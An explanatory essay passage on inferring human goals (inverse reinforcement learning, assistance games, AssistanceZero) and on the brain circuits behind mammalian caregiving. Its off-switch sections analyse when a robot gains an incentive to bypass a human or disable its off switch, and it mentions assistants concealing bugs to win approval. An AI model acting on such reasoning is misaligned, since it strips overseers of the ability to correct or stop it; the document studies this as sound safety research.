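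Copying behaviour is simpler than inferring the goal behind it, but a copy is of little use when circumstances change. A robot that copies a carer's path to the kitchen will walk into a chair left in the way, while one that knows the carer was heading for the kitchen can go round it.

Economists developed similar methods independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under a very high tax on new cars, then used those preferences to predict their behaviour under a lower tax. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where it learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

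### Inferring a preference from two choices

People make mistakes, so a method that assumes perfect choices can fail as soon as it meets a bad one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed only that people are more likely to take better paths:

P(path | θ) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ).

Here f(path) lists the features of a path, such as its length and number of left turns, and θ gives the weight of each feature in the person's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, because this distribution adds the fewest assumptions of all those that match the observed features.

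Suppose a helper wants to know how much a woman values walking through the park. Each minute of walking costs her 1 point, and the helper thinks it equally likely that the park is worth 0, 4 or 8 points to her. On Monday, the park route takes 2 minutes longer than the road, and she chooses the park. On Tuesday, she sets out from somewhere else, the park route takes 6 minutes longer, and she chooses the road. The formula gives:

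| Value of the park | Chance of choosing the park on Monday | Chance of choosing the road on Tuesday | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.12 | 1.00 | 12% |
| 4 points | 0.88 | 0.88 | 77% |
| 8 points | 1.00 | 0.12 | 12% |

Monday's choice makes 0 unlikely but does little to distinguish 4 from 8. Tuesday's choice makes 8 unlikely too. Two choices are enough here because the detours of 2 and 6 minutes lie on either side of the value the helper is trying to learn. If the park had been the quicker route on both days, the helper would have learned very little from her choices.

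Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving, recorded over 12 weeks from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For a new trip with a known start and end, the most likely route under the learned weights shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

Taxi drivers are convenient subjects for inverse reinforcement learning because they can do what they want done. As Christian points out, the method is by default limited to what people can demonstrate, even imperfectly. This is a problem for an old person who wants help getting out of bed and can no longer do it alone. Asking people to compare outcomes avoids part of this problem. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing someone pairs of video clips and asking which was closer to a backflip. The training took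 only a few hundred comparisons, made over about an hour.

### Wanting coffee and wanting someone to have coffee

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a robot that has inferred someone's reward function should not adopt it as its own. For example, a robot might infer from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee. If it adopted their reward function, it would want coffee for itself, which is not what people want from a robot.

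A robot that infers a person's reward function can mistake whom the reward refers to. Suppose the inferred function gives 1 point when "the agent has coffee". If the robot takes itself to be the agent, it will compete with the person for the coffee. The reward has to keep referring to the person, so that the robot earns its point when the person has coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, and the robot gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

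The robot here mistakenly adopts someone else's tastes as its own, whereas the helper in Schwitzgebel's cherry pie example mistakenly assumed that someone else shared its tastes. Even with the right rule, the robot may not be able to tell from one act who is supposed to benefit. For example, a nurse who reaches for a cup may be thirsty or may want a patient to drink.

### A written reward as evidence of what its author meant

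Designers sometimes write reward functions by hand, and these often fail in situations the designers did not foresee. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. People interpret speech similarly. When someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

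The method assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that works well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. If two true rewards would have called for the same behaviour in the training environment, the written reward can't tell the robot which one the designer had in mind.

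Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a map to reach a target. The designer's training map contains only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive into lava on a new map that contains it. A robot that uses inverse reward design remains uncertain about how bad lava is, because a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the training map.

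Uncertainty alone does not change what the robot does. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 3 points, and the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that plans with averages takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. Here the shortcut's worst case is −7, so the robot goes round. In their simulations, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. The task was harder when the written reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, and so could mistake lava for a target.

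A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest it ask the designer about them.

The same reasoning applies to Gans's offer to pay his daughter for helping her brother use the toilet. On the occasions Gans had in mind, the boy already needed to go, so paying for each trip and paying for each need met would have led to the same help. His offer therefore did not settle whether extra trips were good. A daughter who interpreted it this way would have had no reason to force water on her brother if, as inverse reward design assumes, she cared more about what her father meant than about the money.

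### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell noticed is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. A more serious kind comes from potential shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r, because whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that without further assumptions, expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a function of this kind. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula that generates every reward consistent with a given policy: choose any value for each state, and the formula returns a reward that fits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement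 Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about situations that have no chance of arising.

The ambiguity matters when the robot moves somewhere new. Suppose a robot watches people in a building with a lift and learns a reward in which Φ is 5 upstairs and 0 on the ground floor. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains an extra 5 points for pressing the lift button on the ground floor and loses 5 for going back down. It behaves sensibly in that building, but in one with a broken lift it could keep pressing the button for 5 points each time, because the learned reward is for pressing the button, whether or not the lift moves.

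One solution is to watch people in several environments. If they act optimally, seeing them under enough different conditions removes this kind of ambiguity. Another solution is to add an assumption, as economists often do when they fix the reward for one action, such as doing nothing.

A helper may not need to learn the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that leads a player to respond to others approximately as the true reward would. This is a sensible aim for a robot that works with people in familiar surroundings, but even this can be impossible if the robot only sees the players follow one fixed pair of policies.

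### Preferences and irrationality

These results assume that people choose well, or at least that their mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

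Take the compulsive gambler from the first section. Several descriptions fit everything he does:

- He wants to gamble and is good at getting what he wants.
- He wants to keep his savings, but a compulsion defeats him.
- He wants nothing, and his behaviour is pure habit.
- He hates gambling, and always does what he hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. More data cannot help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A robot that tries to maximise a reward inferred this way can score very badly on the person's true reward.

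When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, absurd descriptions of what a person wants are among the simplest. Any description that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and "he wants nothing, and his behaviour is pure habit" contains almost nothing else. Reversing a description, so that someone who pursues what he likes becomes someone who pursues what he hates, adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

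A realistic description of a person is longer because it has to specify each bias. It would have to include facts like the result of one experiment, in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples that the realistic description is longer, and they offer this as a conjecture. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that in a contrived language the realistic description could be the shortest.

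People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest giving robots a small set of them. The robot would need such an assumption even if it asked the gambler what he wants, because his answer is also behaviour. It would have to assume that his regrets on Sunday are better evidence of what he wants than his bets on Saturday. People's accounts of their own values can also change with trivial details, such as the order of the questions.

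The result makes little practical difference for route planning, since it is reasonable to assume that taxi drivers want to reach their destinations. It matters more for care, because a robot carer that refuses to help the gambler bet is relying on the second description in the list. The gambler's behaviour alone cannot show that this description is better than the first, so whoever builds the robot has to decide which of the gambler's actions count as mistakes.

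### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches while the human gets on with a task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the two act together, in what researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state
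- a set Θ of possible values for θ, which represents what the human wants
- a payoff R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not, although it knows how likely each value is. Both then choose actions to maximise the same expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗR]. Neither gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because the robot can only choose actions that score well under θ if it knows θ.

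Efficient behaviour often teaches a robot poorly. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate. In a numerical example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

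Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, she earns 1.04. The robot infers only that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Making one of each would still be the more useful demonstration even if the robot assumed she was acting in her own best interests.

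Robots can also misjudge whether someone is teaching them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a human and a robot do worse together when the robot wrongly assumes she is teaching than when she is teaching and the robot takes her actions literally. This suggests that a robot that can't tell should probably take people's actions literally.

### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan while keeping track of everything the human might want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exponentially faster way to compute solutions, which also works for humans who are not fully rational. Even so, most experiments used tiny grids with at most about ten possible goals.

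In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct action by either player and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

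Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions, which helped slightly. They warn that with this reward the task is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

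AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to act. It is based on AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible future moves. Searching requires estimates of what will happen next and how good it will be, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and bases its search on these predictions.

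The assistant also needs a simulated human to practise with. A program trained purely to maximise reward built much faster than real people do, and one trained purely to imitate them built more slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues combined imitation with planning, using only 18 recorded sessions with five people. They then compared assistants over 1,000 houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | House built by the assistant |
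|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 27% of the work, while the other assistants saved about 2%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

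This is strong evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. But the players' goals were more definite than most people's, because they saw the finished house as a transparent outline and only had to fill it in.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. A coding assistant scored on hidden tests would also have a reason to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed, whereas an assistant trained on users' approval could earn a high score by concealing them.

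### The off-switch game

A robot in an assistance game can have a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action of uncertain value to a human. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and she knows which:

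- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot should wait, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Its incentive to wait is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, which is the expected harm she would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot certain of the action's value would gain nothing by waiting.

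Waiting pays because the human's decision carries information. If a random failure stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4. A human who makes mistakes comes somewhere in between. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 only if e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. A robot that expects more mistakes than this should bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, and argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

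Real errors are probably less common when more is at stake. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and assume that it rises smoothly with U. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction),

where π′ is the slope of π and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second is what her interventions would cost if they were random.

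In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human is not fully rational, a robot that estimates people's preferences with machine learning will leave its off switch alone only if its model represents uncertainty.

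The theorem also depends on the human knowing how good the action is. In a partially observable assistance game, each player sees only part of the world. Suppose the robot has evidence that puts the chance of +10 at 0.6, while the human, who hasn't seen this evidence, puts it at 0.4. She expects the action to be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so she rationally switches the robot off. The robot then estimates that waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 2.8, so it has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. It no longer has this reason if it can show her the evidence. She could also take the robot's proposal as evidence that the action is good, but if she approved every proposal for that reason, the robot would learn nothing from her approval.

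### Does deference end when the robot has learned enough?

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that learning removes it. As the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, it gains less by waiting, and it tolerates fewer mistakes from the human. With the same payoffs as before:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
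|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |

At 99% confidence, the robot would bypass someone who makes the wrong decision one time in a hundred, and few people are more reliable than that.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a good helper should behave this way. If the robot has correctly learned what someone wants, and she is about to stop it by mistake, stopping it would harm her. This is convincing if the robot's confidence is justified. But people most need an off switch when a robot is confident and wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how that could happen. A robot that starts with the wrong assumption about the gambler's rationality can watch him for years and become more and more certain that he wants to gamble. When he tries to switch it off, it may treat this as one of his mistakes.

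Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a second reply in a footnote. Even a robot that knew exactly what someone wanted might lack a fact she knew, and so choose something she could see was disastrous. The off switch would therefore remain useful after the robot had learned her preferences. This is true, provided the robot allows for facts it doesn't know. The reply also becomes weaker as robots come to know more than the people they serve.

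Uncertainty about someone's reward doesn't always make a robot defer to them, even if the robot is well designed and the ambiguity of behaviour means it could never become certain. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, the same action is best under both in the environment where the robot learned them, so the robot has no reason to ask which is right. It also gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision if that decision wouldn't help it tell the possible rewards apart.

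A robot that is still uncertain can also have reason to disable its off switch if it can learn whether an action is good without the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could find out for certain by investigating, and the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 5.08, while disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding is worth 6, if investigating doesn't reduce the payoff.

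The game holds θ fixed, but it could be amended to let θ change over time, as people's wants do. A robot that expected such changes would never finish learning. It would become uncertain again after each period without new information about the person's wants, and so would again have a reason to consult the person. This would preserve some deference, but it would also raise the question of whether the robot may influence how those wants change, which a later section discusses.

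In all of these replies, the robot treats the human's decision to reach for the switch only as evidence about her reward, which falls short of what Darwall calls respect. A designer could include a wish to be obeyed in the human's reward, but the robot would then weigh obedience against everything else she wants. To stop whenever she says so, it needs a separate rule.

### Whether adopting someone's payoff is care

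In the formula U = u + wW from the first section, u stands for everything the agent pursues apart from the recipient's welfare. A robot in an assistance game has no u, because its only payoff is the human's reward. It therefore doesn't help her as a means to anything else, and in this respect its concern is ultimate. But the human's reward represents what she wants rather than her welfare, W, so the robot would help a gambler place a bet even if betting was bad for her.

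The robot in an assistance game is concerned with what the human wants only because the game is defined to give both players the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' results on teaching, learning and deference all follow from that stipulation. The robot does not learn to want things for the human's sake. It only learns what she wants, which is a form of cognitive empathy and doesn't require caring about her. An assistance game therefore describes how an agent would behave if it already had a motive much like care, but doesn't explain how it could acquire one.

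In a trained agent, the stipulation that it serves the human's goal becomes a reward function, and the agent may learn a different goal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant, AssistanceZero, with a program that scored each block against the plan of the training house. The resulting assistant might act for the sake of the player's goal, or it might have learned habits that tend to complete houses. The full version of AssistanceZero at least searches for actions that score well by its best guess of the player's goal, so that goal has a definite role in its design. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant helped just as much.

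## How the mammalian brain produces caregiving

By definition, the robot in an assistance game has a motive much like care, but mammals acquire theirs, often within days. Neuroscientists can now follow much of this process in mice because they can record from, stimulate or silence chosen types of neuron while the animal is behaving.

Much of this research concerns one behaviour, pup retrieval. A newborn mouse is blind and hairless, and outside the nest it gets cold and makes calls too high for people to hear. A responsive adult finds it, picks it up in its mouth and carries it back. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews what happens in the brain during such acts, mainly in rodents whose mothers do most of the caring. Retrieval benefits the pup, but we can't tell from the neural circuitry alone whether the adult is motivated by the pup's welfare.

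### Detecting the pup

Hearing and smell guide the adult to a pup from a distance, while touch and chemicals on the pup's body matter at close range. A female mouse needs her left auditory cortex to recognise pup calls and find the caller efficiently. The calls also reach neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin, which acts as both a hormone and a signal within the brain. Valtcheva (2023) found that pup calls made these neurons fire more in mothers within 25 seconds. Pure tones and adult calls did not, and pup calls had no significant effect in virgins.

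The senses partly compensate for one another. When researchers deprived mother rats of one sense, the mothers responded to pups almost as before, but losing two or more caused severe problems. However, damage to the main olfactory system in mice, or numbing the skin around the mouth in rats, is enough to impair pup retrieval. A pup's odour and calls together produce more activity in the parental circuit than either does alone.

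Whom a mother cares for depends on which cues her species uses and when she learns them. Some species depend heavily on one cue. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias et al., 2022) reports that mother dogs do not accept pups washed immediately after birth, but accept them once they have been bathed in amniotic fluid. A ewe learns to recognise her own lamb in the first hours after birth and rejects others, while rats and dogs will accept a stranger's young.

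### The medial preoptic area

Signals from the pup converge on the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a region at the front of the hypothalamus. Female rats with damage there stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they have no obvious trouble moving or perceiving. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, sheep and marmosets. Electrically stimulating the MPOA, or giving it a local dose of certain hormones, can make virgin females and males behave like mothers.

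A lesion destroys every kind of neuron in the damaged area, so more recent experiments target neurons by the genes they express. Many neurons in the MPOA produce a signalling molecule called galanin. Mice that lose these neurons care less for pups, and activating the neurons makes both sexes groom pups more and makes males less aggressive. Another group of neurons has receptors for the hormone calcitonin. Activating these neurons reduces the killing of pups and increases care, while silencing them disrupts maternal behaviour. A third group, with receptors for oestrogen, becomes more active just before a mouse retrieves a pup. Some neurons belong to more than one of these groups, so the findings for each group partly describe the same cells.

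*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) mapped the connections of the galanin neurons. These neurons receive input from at least 20 brain areas (Leff-Gelman, Pellón-Díaz and colleagues, 2025, *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood*), and their outputs serve different parts of caring. One output promotes grooming through the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps turn motives into movements. Other MPOA neurons drive retrieval through the same region. Most galanin neurons inhibit the cells they contact, so the MPOA may produce care largely by inhibiting some neurons, which can make others more active.

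The MPOA also contributes to mating and to torpor, a state in which an animal saves energy by letting its body cool, so it would be wrong to call it a care centre. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that the galanin neurons represent a general state that makes suitable actions more likely, rather than triggering each action separately. If so, they work more like a drive than a reflex, because the same state can lead to retrieval, grooming or nest building depending on the situation. This is still an interpretation of how the neurons behave.

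### The switch between care and attack

Male mice that have never mated typically attack pups, while virgin females often care for them. Virgins of either sex may also ignore them.

Several groups of neurons oppose care. One group, in the perifornical area, another part of the hypothalamus, promotes neglect and mild aggression in both sexes. Its fibres to one target stop a mouse from investigating pups, those to another make it avoid them, and those to a third promote attack.

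The clearest switch between caring for pups and attacking them involves the medial preoptic area (MPOA) and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a nearby region that helps convert information about pups into motivation. Neurons with oestrogen receptors promote care in the MPOA and attack in the main part of the bed nucleus, and each population inhibits the other.

Mutual inhibition can produce a switch between care and attack instead of a mixture, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the care neurons receive an input of 1 and the attack neurons an input of 0.8, and each population subtracts twice its own activity from the other's input. Whichever population becomes active first silences the other, because the care neurons subtract 2 from 0.8 and the attack neurons subtract 1.6 from 1. If the attack neurons are active and their input falls to 0.4, they subtract only 0.8 from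 the care neurons' input. The care neurons then begin to fire and silence the attack neurons, so a moderate change in input switches the behaviour from attack to care.

Reproductive state affects whether an animal attacks young or cares for them. Coria-Avila and colleagues report that more than 90% of male mice kill pups they meet one to four days after mating, but 80–90% behave parentally if they first meet pups 12 to 50 days after mating. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so the change protects any young the male may have fathered. He doesn't need to recognise them, because the time since mating is a rough guide to whether nearby pups could be his.

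Removing a sense can have a similar effect. The vomeronasal organ, in the nose, detects chemicals on a pup's body when an adult touches the pup. When researchers removed this organ from virgin male mice, or disabled it genetically, the males stopped attacking pups and cared for them. They had no training in care, so the necessary circuits must already have been present, suppressed by signals from the organ.

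Attack and care don't always depend on separate pathways. Weak stimulation of certain neurons in the medial amygdala, which processes social smells, makes male mice groom pups, while strong stimulation of the same neurons can make the mice kill them. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) describes oxytocin pathways that regulate both behaviours in virgin voles. Researchers don't know how the opposing systems interact in most other parts of the brain.

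### How pups become rewarding

Caring for pups takes time and energy that an animal could spend eating or resting. The leading explanation for why animals do it is that the medial preoptic area (MPOA) activates neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that releases dopamine into the nucleus accumbens. This pathway helps make food and drugs attractive, and according to this explanation, it does the same for pups.

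The oldest evidence is behavioural. Mother rats will press a lever to receive pups. Jamieson and Kohl write that mothers press more for pups than for cocaine, but the published comparisons with cocaine appear to have used a different test. In that test, a rat learns to associate one chamber with pups and another with the drug, then chooses between the chambers. *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli* (Mattson, 2001) used this method with mothers at different times after birth.

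Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, studied how mother rats choose between places they associate with pups and with cocaine. On each of four days, a mother spent two hours apart from her pups and then an hour with them in one chamber. She also spent half an hour in another chamber after a dose of cocaine. Afterwards, she could move freely between the chambers for an hour, with neither pups nor cocaine present. The dose was kept low so that about equal numbers of mothers would prefer each chamber, which means that whether mothers prefer the pup chamber depends partly on the dose.

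Just before the test, some mothers received an anaesthetic in one of two neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex:

| Area silenced | Preferred the pup chamber | Preferred the cocaine chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex (7 rats) | 71% | 0% |
| Infralimbic cortex (9 rats) | 0% | 78% |

Silencing either area did not stop mothers from preferring a chamber associated with pups or cocaine to an empty or saline-paired one. The two areas thus seem to affect which reward takes priority more than how attractive each one is. Silencing the infralimbic cortex also disrupted care. None of the seven mothers gathered her scattered litter within half an hour, whereas all seven that received salt water did.

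### Learning from contact with a pup

*A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines what dopamine contributes to pup retrieval as virgin female mice learn the behavior. Dopamine neurons in the VTA became active when a mouse touched a pup, and their activity peaked just after she lifted it. At first, this response was about as large as the response to an unexpected treat, but it shrank with practice. After a strong response on one trial, a mouse also tended to approach the pup faster on the next.

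This pattern fits reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected:

δ = r − V.

If contact with a pup gives a reward of r = 1 and the mouse expects nothing, the prediction error δ is 1. Once she has learned to expect 0.9, finding the pup gives an error of 0.1, and failing to find it gives −0.9. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use this kind of error to adjust an agent's behaviour.

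Xie and colleagues tested the idea by playing one of two tones before a door opened. One tone usually meant that the mouse could reach a pup, and the other that she could not. Over many trials, the dopamine response to the pup shrank and the response to the opening door grew. An unexpected pup produced a larger response than an expected one, and when an expected pup was missing, activity dipped slightly. Most mice responded weakly or not at all to the tones, which fits the idea less well because the tones also predicted the pup.

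The researchers then used light to silence the dopamine neurons on every other trial, whenever a mouse's snout came within about 3 cm of the pup's starting position. These mice were much slower to retrieve pups than control mice and needed more trials to reach the same standard, mainly because they took longer to approach. But they did equally well on trials with and without the light. The loss of dopamine during contact therefore seems to have weakened what the mice learned for later trials, rather than making retrieval harder at that moment.

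Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, found a related effect in rats. On each of four days, the researchers returned pups to females after an hour's separation. They then withheld the pups from half the females. The tail of the ventral tegmental area, which inhibits dopamine neurons, became more active in mothers whose pups were withheld than in mothers who got their pups back or in virgins whose pups were withheld. With five animals in each group, this is modest evidence of a prediction error when expected pups don't return.

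Xie and colleagues conclude that contact with the pup is itself the reward. Their results support this over the idea that care must lead to food or another benefit for the adult. The results don't show that the reward depends on the pup's welfare, since dopamine activity peaked just after the mouse lifted the pup, while the pup was still outside the nest and no warmer than before.

### From the preoptic area to dopamine

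None of these experiments established that the MPOA supplies the dopamine signal. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*, published in July 2026, tested that link directly. It identifies MPOA neurons that project to the VTA and respond to prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in milk production. Stimulating this pathway released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and made virgin females interact more with pups. Inhibiting it blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause.

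The connection exists and can affect care, but the wider model is less secure, because Jamieson and Kohl still regard how infant cues acquire their positive value as an open question. They also describe evidence that retrieval involves unpleasant feelings. In virgin female mice, pup distress calls can be aversive. The calls activate neurons in the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events, and these neurons are also active during retrieval. Damaging or silencing the habenula in first-time mothers disrupts retrieval and nest building.

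A female mouse may retrieve a pup partly because the pup attracts her and partly because its cries distress her. The distress resembles affective empathy, but it could equally make her walk away. Attraction to the pup would explain why she goes towards the noise.

### Hormones, experience and competing needs

Pregnancy prepares the circuit for caregiving before birth. In mice, the hormone oestradiol makes galanin neurons in the MPOA less active at rest but easier to excite, while progesterone leads them to form new connections. The neurons then respond more strongly and selectively to pups. If researchers delete the receptor for either hormone from these neurons, care no longer increases during pregnancy. Oestradiol induces maternal behaviour in mice within hours of a fall in progesterone, but prolonged exposure to oestradiol after that fall impairs pup retrieval.

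Prolactin acts on the brain as well as the breast. Mothers without its receptors in the MPOA can still produce milk but don't care for their young. A narrower deletion, described in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, delayed pup retrieval but didn't change grooming, nest building or crouching over pups. Oxytocin seems most important for starting care. Mice that lack it take longer to begin, but their care is then close to normal.

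Experience can have a similar effect, so hormones are not essential. Virgin female rats that spend time with pups every day often begin to retrieve and lick them and adopt a nursing posture after about a week, even if researchers have removed their ovaries or pituitary gland. Exposure doesn't always work, since none of the virgins that Pérez-Gozalbo and colleagues housed with a mother and litter became maternal. Mice can also learn by watching an experienced mother, who may herd them towards the pups. Repeated exposure to pups weakens a pathway that makes their distress calls unpleasant, and it engages the dopamine neurons that respond to contact.

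Other needs compete with care. Hunger activates neurons that inhibit the MPOA, and a hungry virgin female mouse may neglect or attack pups. Whether she does depends partly on her ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, which changes over her reproductive cycle. Virgin females with enough experience of pups don't attack them when hungry. The presence of pups can also make a hungry mouse eat less.

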